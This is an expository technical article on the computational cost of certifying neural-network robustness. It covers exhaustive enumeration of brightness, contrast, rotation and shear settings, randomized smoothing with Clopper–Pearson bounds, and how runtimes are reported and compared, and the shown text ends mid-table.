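# The runtime of certified robustness: exhaustive enumeration, randomized smoothing, and why some inputs take far longer than others

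## What a robustness certificate is and how its cost is measured

A robustness certificate is a guarantee that a classifier's prediction on one input stays the same under every perturbation in a stated set. The classifier is typically a neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. The perturbation set might contain every change of brightness within some range, every small rotation, or every alteration of the pixels up to a given total size. Interest in such guarantees grew after researchers found adversarial examples, which are inputs with alterations too small for a person to see that still change the network's prediction. Computing one certificate takes from a few milliseconds to several hours, depending on the network, the perturbation set, the method and the input.

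Even obvious changes to an image can make a classifier fail. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS* (short for transformation-specific smoothing), report that random brightness changes of up to 40% in either direction cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An engineer worried about one photograph can search for a brightness setting that flips the prediction. Finding one proves the photograph is vulnerable, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove it is safe, because the search may have been too weak (Li, 2023, *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*). Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, found up to 64.8 times more failures by checking every brightness setting than by using a search guided by the network's gradients. That ratio probably exaggerates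 the danger, because it counts failing settings rather than failing images, and a search needs to find only one failing setting to show that an image is vulnerable.

### One image, one range of brightness

Suppose a network F labels a photograph x "dog". Each pixel value is an integer from 0 to 255, and the perturbation T(x; c) adds the same number c to all of them. Let c lie anywhere between −100 and 100, the range that Pei and colleagues tested. A certificate for x is then the statement

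F(T(x; c)) = F(x) for every c in [−100, 100].

The value c can take infinitely many values, but after rounding they produce only about 200 different images. Running the network on each of them (enumeration) proves or refutes the statement. Most perturbation sets are far too large to enumerate. If an attacker may set every pixel of a 28-by-28 grey image independently, there are 256^784 possible images. Methods for such sets either derive bounds from the network's weights or, in randomized smoothing, run the network on many noisy copies of the input and draw a statistical conclusion.

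A certificate does not depend on the true label, so a network that calls a cat "dog" at all 200 settings still gets one. Papers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and the method also certifies. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report that the method certified 70.06% of the images for one ImageNet classifier, but certified accuracy was 56.08%. About one image in seven was therefore certified with the wrong label.

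Certified accuracy also depends on how large the perturbations may be. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. The radius limits the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

### What a certifier can conclude

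A certifier is sound if it issues a certificate only when the prediction is stable, and complete if it issues one whenever the prediction is stable. A program that never certifies anything is sound and finishes at once, so a certifier's runtime means little without its certified accuracy.

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), expresses the difference through a margin. For a given wrong class, take the network's score for the right class minus its score for the wrong one, and let m be the smallest value of that difference anywhere in the perturbation set. If m is positive for every wrong class, no perturbation in the set changes the prediction. A complete method decides exactly whether m is positive. An incomplete method usually computes a lower bound on m, which is easier. If m is 0.8, a lower bound of 0.1 yields a certificate but a looser bound of −0.3 does not, even though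 the input is equally robust in both cases.

In practice there are three outcomes:

- certified: the prediction is stable throughout the set;
- shown vulnerable: the certifier has found a perturbed input that changes the prediction;
- undecided: the bound was too loose, the evidence too thin or the time too short.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks, scores these outcomes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided result earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two programs contradict each other, the one reporting a violation must produce the offending input, which the organizers can check with a single forward pass, meaning one evaluation of the network. Rounding in computer arithmetic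 can change the result of this check in borderline cases, so the 2026 rules put counterexamples that work only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category.

Exact, or complete, verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. In their survey, Li and colleagues treated one day per input as the limit of feasibility, and the complete methods they examined took longer than that on large models.

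Randomized smoothing is much easier to scale, but its certificates are sound only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues allowed a failure probability of 0.1% per image, so the expected number of false certificates over the 500 ImageNet images they tested is at most 0.5. The method also produces no counterexamples. When the evidence is insufficient, it abstains and leaves the input undecided.

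### Robust at this size, or robust up to what size

A fixed-size question has the form "Is the prediction stable for every brightness change up to 40?" The corresponding largest-size question is "What is the largest brightness change up to which the prediction is stable?" Comparing the largest size with 40 answers the fixed-size question, but knowing whether the prediction is stable up to 40 does not determine the largest size. The two questions can require vastly different amounts of computation.

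The gap between checking a given radius and finding the largest provable one is widest in randomized smoothing. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues returns the largest radius it can prove, and in their experiments it evaluated 100,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate that radius. Their formula implies that 40 copies would be enough to prove a radius of one standard deviation of the noise at the same 99.9% confidence, if every copy came back with the same class. A user who only needed that radius would not need the other 99,960 copies, which serve to prove a larger one. For rotations, Li and colleagues in *TSS* fix the required radius in advance and stop sampling as soon as the evidence is strong enough to prove it.

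An enumeration program can test brightness changes of ±1, then ±2, and so on until the first failure, which marks the edge of the stable range. This never takes more than the roughly 200 runs needed for a full fixed-size check. A solver that returns only yes or no for a given size must be run repeatedly. If each query halves the interval, finding the largest stable whole-number brightness change between 0 and 100 takes up to seven queries.

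Those queries can take different amounts of time. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes an early exact solver that took from a few seconds to a few hours per query on a small network for aircraft collision avoidance. Queries with larger perturbations took longer.

### Counting the work

For methods that only run the network and look at its output, a simple model covers most of the cost:

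time per input = number of forward passes × time per pass + overhead.

The method and the perturbation set mostly determine the number of passes, but with some methods the input also affects it. The time per pass depends on the network and the hardware. Overhead includes making the transformed images and computing any bounds the certificate needs.

Batching lowers the average time per pass without changing the number of passes, because a graphics processor (GPU) can evaluate many images in parallel. On a laptop with a GTX 1070 GPU, Pei and colleagues cut the time per image from 103.9 to 5.9 milliseconds for VGG-19, a large image classifier, and from 33.6 to 0.17 milliseconds for Rambo, a network that steers a self-driving car.

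Pei and colleagues' test of contrast changes, which needs up to 32,512 passes per image, can be used to check the runtime model. VGG-19 would need about 56 minutes if the passes ran one at a time. At the batched rate, they should take 192 seconds. The measured average was 225.3 seconds, so forward passes account for most of the runtime. This is consistent with Pei and colleagues' claim that transforming an image takes much less time than evaluating it. For Rambo, the same calculation gives 5.5 seconds, but the measured time was 75.1 seconds. Either batching made the passes so fast that overhead took up most of the runtime, or the full run never reached the batched speed.

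Times in seconds are also hard to compare between papers. Pei and colleagues needed 50.8 milliseconds for one unbatched pass through ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to run 100,100 noisy copies of each ImageNet image through the same architecture on an RTX 2080 Ti, or 1.1 milliseconds per pass. The 46-fold difference comes from hardware and batching, not the certification method. The TSS experiments used yet another GPU, a Tesla T4. The number of forward passes does not depend on hardware or batching, so it is the better basis for comparison.

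Counting passes through the network is an imperfect measure of runtime. A batched pass through VGG-19 took about 35 times as long as one through Rambo, so a count should be reported with the name of the network. Verifiers that work from the network's weights also spend much of their effort computing bounds, which a count of ordinary passes misses. These verifiers can be compared fairly only on common hardware. In the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, teams used their own machines, with anything from 4 to 40 processors. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) call the resulting times incomparable in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*. From 2021 the organizers ran every program themselves on rented machines of equal cost.

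Even a count of passes depends on which steps are included. In the ImageNet experiment of Zargarbashi and colleagues, standard smoothing uses 2,000 passes per image: 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. Their substitute, which offers a weaker guarantee, certifies the label with a single pass. This cuts the passes for certification 1,950-fold but the total only 39-fold, from 2,000 to 51. The 39-fold reduction is the relevant one for a user who does not yet have the label.

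### From many inputs to one reported time

Certification times can vary widely from input to input. In a hypothetical example, ten inputs take 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 577 seconds. Papers usually summarize such times with one number.

| Reporting rule | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | 60 s |
| Median | 2.5 s |
| Slowest input | 577 s |
| Mean, with a 100 s limit and the slow input counted as 100 s | 12.3 s |
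| Mean, with inputs over 100 s left out | 2.6 s |

The slow input accounts for 96% of the total runtime. Doubling the speed on the other nine would lower the mean only from 60 to 58.9 seconds. The mean is still the right figure for calculating the total computing bill, but the slowest inputs matter more for a system that must answer before a deadline.

Li and colleagues publish only average times per image for *TSS*, which on ImageNet are 45.1 seconds for brightness and 2,358.1 seconds for rotation. An average is close to the time for any one image when every image gets the same number of passes, as in Cohen and colleagues' procedure. For rotation, sampling stops early on some images, so the average could mean that each image takes about 39 minutes or that some finish quickly and others take much longer.

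Time limits affect both the average runtime and the certified accuracy, because an input that hits the limit becomes undecided. In VNN-COMP, whoever proposes a benchmark sets the limit for each case, within a total of six hours, which allows six cases of an hour each or 100 cases of 3.6 minutes. The 2026 rules give no bonus for speed, so a program is not penalized for running up to the limit. A reported runtime can also reflect a limit that researchers chose. Li and colleagues tuned DeepG, an earlier certifier, to spend roughly 1,000 seconds per image in their comparison, so that figure doesn't show how quickly DeepG could have certified an easy image.

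The treatment of start-up time can decide how programs rank on easy inputs. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that the organizers subtracted each program's start-up time, which they estimated as its shortest run on any case, including trivial networks. They then counted any corrected time under one second as one second. Some programs started faster on the CPU than on the GPU, so the subtraction was too small for their GPU runs and unintentionally penalized them.

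Misclassified inputs can also distort the average runtime. They cannot count towards certified accuracy, so a program may drop them after one prediction. In the TSS rotation test on ImageNet, the classifier got only 46.2% of unperturbed images right. If the rest took almost no time, averaging over all images instead of only the correctly classified ones would cut the reported time by more than half.

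A certifier may also do some of its work before the first input arrives. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a program that computes Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes, once after training. Each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network, compared with median times of 10 milliseconds to 7.3 seconds for other approaches. The 8 milliseconds do not include the initial computation. If that computation took an hour, it would add 0.36 seconds per image over ten thousand images, which is 45 times the reported time per certificate. Over ten million images, it would add about a third of a millisecond per image.

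## Checking every possible transformed image: VeriVis

VeriVis is the enumeration program that Pei and colleagues used for the brightness and contrast checks in the previous section. Given an image, a transformation and a range of settings, it either certifies, with no statistical error, that no setting in the range changes the prediction, or returns a transformed image that does change it. The program needs only the network's output, so it also works on commercial image-recognition services whose networks are secret. Li and colleagues later ran a similar enumeration as a baseline for TSS.

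### From infinitely many settings to a finite list

Rounding makes the number of distinct images finite for rotation, as it does for brightness. A digital image stores its pixels at whole-number positions, so if the rotation software rounds its results, a slightly different angle usually gives exactly the same image. As the angle increases, the image changes only when some pixel crosses a rounding boundary.

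Pei and colleagues use the name critical parameter values for a finite list of settings that covers all of these images. The list c₁ < c₂ < … < c_N must have the following property for every setting c between two neighbours:

T(x; c) = T(x; cᵢ) or T(x; c) = T(x; cᵢ₊₁).

Testing the N settings on the list therefore covers the whole continuous range.

To build the list, VeriVis goes through the positions each pixel could move to and the brightness values it could take, and solves for a setting that produces each outcome. It then merges and sorts the results for all pixels. The list depends on the image's size but not its content, so the same list works for every image of that size.

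The published algorithm can miss some images because, when many settings give the same outcome for a pixel, it picks one of them at random. For example, if one pixel moves at 0.99 degrees and another at 1.00 degrees, there is an image between those angles in which only the first pixel has moved, and random picks can easily skip it. A safe implementation computes the exact angles at which pixels move, called crossing angles, and tests one angle inside each interval between them. This takes about one forward pass per crossing angle, so the counts below are still a fair measure of the work.

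### Brightness and contrast

When the brightness changes, all pixels cross a rounding line at the same values of c, because they all start at whole numbers. These critical values are the whole numbers, and Pei and colleagues count 200 of them in their range. The count is O(1), meaning it stays below a fixed limit regardless of image size.

Contrast takes many more checks because it multiplies each pixel by c, so pixels of different brightness change at different values of c. A pixel of brightness b becomes a when c equals a/b, so Pei and colleagues use all such ratios as critical values. There are at most 256 × 256 = 65,536 of them, so the count is also O(1). The range they tested, from half to double the original contrast, has 32,512. The 32,512 figure appears to include duplicates such as 1/2 and 2/4. Only about 20,000 of the ratios in this range are distinct, so removing the duplicates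 would save roughly 40% of the passes.

Whether the list of ratios is complete depends on how the software rounds. Take c = 0.9975, which turns a pixel of 240 into 239.4 and a pixel of 150 into 149.6. Rounding down gives 239 and 149, and the ratio 254/255 on the list gives the same pair. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 239 and 150, and no ratio on the list produces that pair. With that rule, the enumeration would skip some images. A difference of one brightness level will rarely change a prediction, but a certificate has to hold for every setting in the range, including those that produce the skipped images. One fix is to compute the points where rounding changes, (a − ½)/b, and test a setting between each neighbouring pair.

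### Translation, rotation and shear

For transformations that move pixels, the count can depend on the image size. Let n be the number of pixels, which is 50,176 for a 224-by-224 image.

Translation shifts the whole image, and rounding limits the shift to whole pixels. If the shift can be as large as the image, there are O(n) possible shifts. Pei and colleagues allowed at most 10 pixels in each direction, which they count as 400 shifts at every image size. Including both ends of each range would give 441 shifts, and 201 settings for brightness. Their counts seem to leave out one end of each range, which a complete check must include.

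Rotation moves each pixel along a circle. A pixel at (i, j), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

(i cos c − j sin c, i sin c + j cos c).

The rounded position changes only when the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. A pixel at (1, 0), for example, stays in place until sin c reaches 0.5, at 30 degrees, and then jumps to (1, 1). Just after 60 degrees, cos c falls below 0.5 and the pixel jumps to (0, 1). In general, a pixel that starts at (i, j) reaches a crossing point (i′, j′) at the angle

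c = arccos[(ii′ + jj′) / (√(i² + j²) √(i′² + j′²))].

Pei and colleagues' formula has ij + i′j′ in the numerator. This is presumably a misprint, because it would put the first jump at 64 degrees instead of 30.

Pei and colleagues give a growth rate of O(n²) for rotation, because each of the n pixels can land on at most about n positions. This is an upper limit, and the real count grows more slowly. When the image turns through a small angle of Δ radians, a pixel at (x, y) crosses about Δ(|x| + |y|) rounding lines. Summed over a square image with sides of s pixels, this gives about Δs³/2 crossings. Pixels a quarter turn apart cross at the same angle, which leaves about Δs³/8 distinct angles. Since n = s², the count grows roughly as n^1.5 for a fixed range of angles. For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, the formula predicts about 98,000 angles at 224 by 224, and Pei and colleagues report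 95,496. At 299 by 299 it predicts about 233,000, and they report 225,552. (Their introduction gives 95,496 for the larger size, but their table and this estimate both tie it to the smaller one.)

Shear slants the image by sliding each row sideways in proportion to its distance from a fixed line. Pei and colleagues also slide the columns, with a separate setting, and give a growth rate of O(n³). Their count at 224 by 224 is 250,000, or 500 × 500. The 500 can be reproduced by counting critical values, the settings at which a row moves by one more pixel. A row at distance j does so each time j times the setting passes 0.5, 1.5 and so on. With settings up to 0.01, rows 50 to 224 pass 0.5 and rows 150 to 224 also pass 1.5, which makes 250 critical values. Negative settings add another 250. At 299 by 299 the count is 810,000, which is 3.2 times as many. Growth in proportion to n² would give about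 the same ratio, while n³ would give 5.7.

### From counts to running time

The table below lists these counts with running times. The ResNet-50 times are estimates, equal to each count multiplied by the 50.8 milliseconds that Pei and colleagues measured for one unbatched pass. The VGG-19 times are the averages they measured for the full enumeration with batching.

| Transformation and range | Growth rate given | Images to check at 224 × 224 | ResNet-50, estimated | VGG-19, measured |
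|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±100 | O(1) | 200 | 10 s | 5 s |
| Translation, ±10 pixels | O(n) | 400 | 20 s | 8.6 s |
| Contrast, 0.5 to 2 | O(1) | 32,512 | 28 min | 3.8 min |
| Rotation, ±2° | O(n²) | 95,496 | 81 min | 12 min |
| Shear, ±0.01 | O(n³) | 250,000 | 3.5 h | 31 min |

The growth rate is a poor guide to the time needed for an image of a given size. The number of contrast changes to check is constant, while the number of translations grows with image size, yet checking contrast takes 26 times as long on VGG-19. The time also depends on the range of changes checked. The number of rotation angles rises roughly in proportion to the range, so checking rotations of up to 30 degrees either way would take about 1.4 million passes, or 20 hours on ResNet-50 at the unbatched speed.

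The measured times also show that batching helps on long jobs. VGG-19 took 25 milliseconds per image for brightness but about 7.5 for rotation and shear, probably because the brightness job had only 200 images over which to spread the start-up time. Newer hardware lowers all of these times. At the 1.1 milliseconds per pass that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's smoothing experiment implies for ResNet-50, the 95,496 rotations would take under two minutes.

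Checking a commercial service takes much longer. Pei and colleagues paid $0.001 per query and waited between 0.5 and 1 second for each answer. A full rotation check of one photograph would cost about $95 and take at least 13 hours if the queries ran one after another. They therefore left rotation out of their tests of these services.

Combining two transformations multiplies their counts, because every setting of one has to be checked with every setting of the other. Brightness and translation need 200 × 400 = 80,000 passes, which take about 68 minutes at the ResNet-50 rate. Brightness and rotation need 19 million passes, or 11 days. Rotation and shear need 24 billion, or 38 years.

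An image can pass the check for each transformation separately and still fail when the transformations are combined, so combinations are worth checking despite the extra computation. In tests that combined blur, brightness and translation on MobileNet, a small image classifier, Pei and colleagues found more violations (settings that change the prediction) than the product of the separate counts.

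Multiplying the lists is valid only if the software rounds after each transformation. Many programs rotate and resize an image in a single step and round once at the end. The angle at which a pixel crosses a rounding boundary then depends on the resizing factor, so a grid built from two separate lists can miss images.

### Why vulnerable images take less time

In a full enumeration, every image of the same size needs the same number of passes. The times measured above are for full enumerations, because Pei and colleagues wanted to count all the violations. A user who only needs to know whether an image is robust can stop at the first violation. If the image is robust, the program must check the whole list. If it stops after 90,000 of the 95,496 rotations without finding a violation, the user still doesn't know whether the image is robust.

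Suppose K of the N settings are violations and the program tests the settings in random order. The violations split the N − K harmless settings into K + 1 groups: those before the first violation, those between the first and the second, and so on. On average the groups are equally long, so the program tests (N − K)/(K + 1) harmless settings before it reaches a violation. Including the violation itself, the expected number of checks is

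(N − K)/(K + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(K + 1).

ResNet-50 averaged 43 violations among the 200 brightness settings. For an image with exactly 43 violations, the expected number of checks is 201/44, or about 5. The next table applies the formula to ResNet-50's average number of violations for each transformation.

| Transformation | Average violations per image | Expected checks to find one | Checks for a certificate |
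|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 43 | 5 | 200 |
| Translation | 19 | 20 | 400 |
| Contrast | 8,596 | 4 | 32,512 |
| Rotation | 9,758 | 10 | 95,496 |
| Shear | 6,224 | 40 | 250,000 |

At 50.8 milliseconds per pass, rejecting an image with the average number of shear violations would take about 2 seconds, while certifying a robust image would take 3.5 hours. These times are calculated, because Pei and colleagues did not time runs that stop early.

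The averages come from only ten images per transformation and don't show how much the images differ. If five of the ten had no brightness violations and the other five had 86 each, the average would still be 43. The five images without violations would need 200 checks each and the other five would need between two and three, so the mean would be about 101 checks instead of 5.

Vulnerable images with very few violations take the longest to reject. With a single violation among the 95,496 rotations, the program would need about 47,700 checks on average, or 40 minutes on ResNet-50. The number of violations also varies widely between networks. For shear, VGG-19 averaged 61,593 violations per image and MobileNet averaged 10.1. An image with the VGG-19 average would take about 4 checks to reject, and one with the MobileNet average would take about 22,500.

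Early stopping saves less when more images are robust. Pei and colleagues tested MobileNet on 100,000 ImageNet test images using four simple transformations with only three or four settings each. Depending on the transformation, MobileNet kept its prediction under every setting for 28.5% to 34.6% of the images, with an average of 31.7%. The share of robust images was lower for transformations with more settings. But if 31.7% of images were still robust to 200 brightness settings and the rest needed 5 checks each, the average would be about 67 checks per image, a third of the full 200, and the robust images would account for 95% of all checks.

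Testing settings in a well-chosen order can find a violation sooner than testing them in random order. For average blur, Pei and colleagues show an image on which almost every blur wider than 6 pixels changed MobileNet's prediction, so it makes sense to try the strongest blur first. They found no obvious pattern for brightness or most of the other transformations, which makes random order a reasonable default. Random order also helps because neighbouring settings produce similar images, so violations may lie close together near the end of a list sorted from smallest to largest.

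### Interpolation and unrounded pixels

VeriVis's counts for rotation and shear assume that each pixel moves to the nearest grid position and keeps its brightness. Image software often uses bilinear interpolation instead, which gives smoother results by computing each new pixel as a weighted average of the four original pixels closest to the point it came from. The weights change continuously with the angle, so the brightness does too. Balunović, Baader and colleagues conclude in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that enumeration cannot work in this setting because there are infinitely many different images.

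If the software rounds the interpolated brightness to whole numbers, the number of images is finite again, but much larger. Over the 4-degree range, a pixel in a 224-by-224 image crosses about 8 rounding lines on average, so it moves past roughly 8 neighbouring pixels. If neighbours differ by 10 brightness levels, its value crosses about 80 rounding points. Across all the pixels of a grey image, this gives about 4 million settings, which would take more than two days to run through ResNet-50 one at a time. The rounding points also depend on the content of the image, so every image would need its own list of settings.

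Balunović and colleagues developed an alternative called DeepG. For each pixel, it computes lower and upper bounds on brightness, each a linear function of the rotation angle. A second program then tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image within those bounds. The bounds also include images that no rotation produces, so the proof can fail even when the prediction is stable.

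Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present a faster version, Super-DeepG, in *Certified geometric robustness*. They tested rotations of up to 10 degrees either way on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. Both programs certified 65 of 100 images. DeepG took 2,389.7 seconds per image on a CPU and Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds on a GPU, so part of the difference comes from the hardware. If the software moved pixels to the nearest position instead, the formula above suggests that enumeration would need only about 1,400 passes per image. Enumeration can also be practical for images this small, but it certifies robustness to different rotated images, because the two kinds of software don't produce the same ones.

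The brightness count depends on rounding in the same way. If the software converts pixels to decimal fractions first and never rounds them again, adding 0.3 and adding 0.4 give the network different inputs. The 200 whole-number settings then no longer cover the range, so a verifier has to work with the continuous range, as VeeP does by splitting it into small intervals.

Another solution is to build the rounding into the system, as Jia and Rinard (2021) do in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* by adding a layer that rounds every input to a fixed grid before it reaches the network. The deployed system uses the same layer, so the network can never receive an input outside the list of checked inputs. Because the check runs on the deployed software, it also accounts for rounding errors in computer arithmetic. Verifiers that model the network mathematically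 can give wrong answers because they ignore these errors.

Jia and Rinard tested this on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The networks take five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The grid has 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. Checking all of them took 0.384 seconds for a small network and 0.866 seconds for a larger one. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal computation, took 171 seconds to check one safety property of the larger network.

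The method suits this task because there are few inputs and a coarse grid is accurate enough. It is also fast because the networks are tiny, with at most seven hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each check took about a millionth of a second. Running ResNet-50 once for each check, without batching, would take 12 hours on the laptop that Pei and colleagues used.

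## Randomized smoothing with a fixed number of samples

Enumeration cannot cover an attacker who changes every pixel independently, so randomized smoothing classifies a random sample of noisy copies of the image instead. The share of copies that get the same class determines how far the image can change without affecting the result. Cohen and colleagues gave the method its standard form.

### From noisy copies to a certified radius

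Randomized smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, then passes the noisy copy to an ordinary network, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier returns most often under this noise. The top-class probability p is the probability that the base classifier returns that class on one noisy copy. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a system that relies on the certificate must also predict from noisy copies.

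If p is above one half, the smoothed prediction stays the same for every change to the image with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at p = 0.9 and 2.33 at p = 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The proof is based on the worst base classifier consistent with p. Adding a vector to the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same vector. Cohen and colleagues show that this shift reduces the top class's share of the copies most when a flat boundary, perpendicular to the shift, separates that class from the rest. If p is 0.9, the boundary is 1.28σ from the image, because 90% of the copies fall on the same side as the image. A shift of length r towards the boundary reduces this distance to 1.28σ − r, so the class keeps its majority as long as r is less than 1.28σ.

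The radius is exact for a network with a flat boundary between two classes, but it can be much too small for other networks. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed prediction is the same everywhere, even though the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

The formula can also be too cautious when there are many classes. A fuller version uses the probability of the runner-up class, p_B:

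R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

The simpler formula sets p_B to 1 − p, its largest possible value. Suppose the base classifier returns "wolf" on 45% of copies and no other class on more than 5%. The fuller formula gives a radius of 0.76σ, but the simpler one cannot certify the image, however many samples are drawn. Cohen and colleagues chose the simpler formula because they found that the classifier usually assigns the remaining copies to a single runner-up class, in which case the two formulas nearly agree.

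The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224-by-224 colour image has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, while the largest radius that could be certified in the experiments at this noise level was 1.9. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel or 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. Networks trained only on clean images often fail under so much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

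### The procedure step by step

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and pick the most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p from this count, using a method that overestimates p with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σ Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise, abstain.

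The second step needs fresh copies because the class that wins a sample tends to have a larger share of it than its true probability. If two classes each had a probability of exactly one half, one of them would usually get slightly more than half of the copies by chance. Counting the same copies again would treat that chance excess as evidence that the class is more probable than the other.

Picking the wrong class in the first step rarely produces a false certificate. If the chosen class has a true probability of one half or less, it passes the final test with probability at most 0.001. The procedure usually abstains after another 100,000 forward passes.

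The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of n copies get the chosen class, the bound is the value q for which

P(at least k of n copies agree, if p = q) = α.

A value of p below q would make the observed count even less likely. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, so the guarantee holds for any sample size.

### Why the procedure needs so many copies

The best possible result is that all n copies agree. If p equals q, this happens with probability qⁿ, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is α^(1/n). After 100 unanimous copies, the bound is 0.933, so the certificate must still allow for the base classifier returning other classes on up to 6.7% of copies.

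Putting α^(1/n) into the radius formula gives the largest possible certified radius for any image, however robust it is. The times below assume 1.1 milliseconds per pass, based on Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment.

| Copies | Highest lower bound on p | Largest certifiable radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ | 0.1 s |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 1.1 s |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ | 11 s |
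| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ | 110 s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.3σ | 18 min |

Each row takes ten times as much work as the one before but adds less to the radius. Cohen and colleagues give a rough figure of 100,000 copies for a radius of 4σ, but their formula gives about 218,000.

The extra copies mainly help images on which the base classifier almost never changes its answer. If p is 0.9, knowing p exactly would give a radius of only 1.28σ. A typical sample of 10,000 copies certifies a radius of 1.23σ, and one of 100,000 certifies 1.26σ.

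In published results for ImageNet at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy falls from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2.0, because the ceiling lies at 1.9. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) call these sudden drops "certified accuracy waterfalls". With 100,000 copies, the procedure cannot certify any image at radius 2.0, even if the image is robust there.

A user who needs radius 2.0 can either take at least 218,000 noisy copies, which would take about four minutes per image, or increase the noise. Doubling σ to 1.0 doubles the largest radius that a given number of copies can certify, without increasing the runtime, and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rises to 19%. However, the classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images falls from 57% to 44%.

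Easy images can be given only slightly more noise than hard ones, because a certificate has to compare the image with every neighbour inside the radius, and the neighbours may have different noise levels. Súkeník and colleagues calculate that for a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999, no certificate can cover a neighbour whose σ is less than 95.3% of the image's own. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4%. Certifying a useful radius requires the noise levels to be even closer.

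A stricter failure probability requires far fewer extra copies than a larger radius does. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same ceiling. If the number of copies stays at 100,000, the ceiling falls from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. This fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to α.

### Measured times on images

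Cohen and colleagues measured 110 seconds per ImageNet image and 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) timed the same kinds of network on a different GPU.

| Experiment | Network | GPU | Copies | Time per image | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | RTX 2080 Ti | 100,100 | 15 s | 0.15 ms |
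| Voráček and Hein, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | Tesla V100 | 100,000 | 9.8 s | 0.10 ms |
| Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | RTX 2080 Ti | 100,100 | 110 s | 1.1 ms |
| Voráček and Hein, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Tesla V100 | 10,000 | 8.7 s | 0.87 ms |

The second ImageNet time is much shorter mainly because it uses a tenth as many copies. With 100,000 copies, the same setup would take about 87 seconds.

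At 15 seconds each, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 42 hours for one noise level. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images, which takes about 15 hours. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. This estimate uses the 110 seconds per image measured in 2019, so it applies to an old GPU, not current hardware.

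Some recent experiments use far fewer copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test used 1,950 certification passes, which would limit the radius to about 2.7σ at α = 0.001.

Adding GPUs shortens the wait because each noisy copy can be processed independently. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023) therefore call smoothing "an embarrassingly parallel process" in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*. A hundred GPUs could in principle certify an ImageNet image in little more than a second, but the total computation would stay the same.

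Smoothed prediction takes much less time without a certificate. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 noisy copies of an image. At σ = 0.25, the classifier was right on 65% of images and wrong on 23%, and it abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69% and wrong on 30%, and it abstained on 1%. Most of the images on which it abstained with 100 copies were therefore ones it got wrong with 10,000.

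### Easy and hard images take the same time

In the fixed-budget procedure, the number of passes does not depend on the results. The table shows what the procedure can prove with 100,000 copies for five hypothetical images.

| Copies with the chosen class | Lower bound on p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | certified up to 3.8σ |
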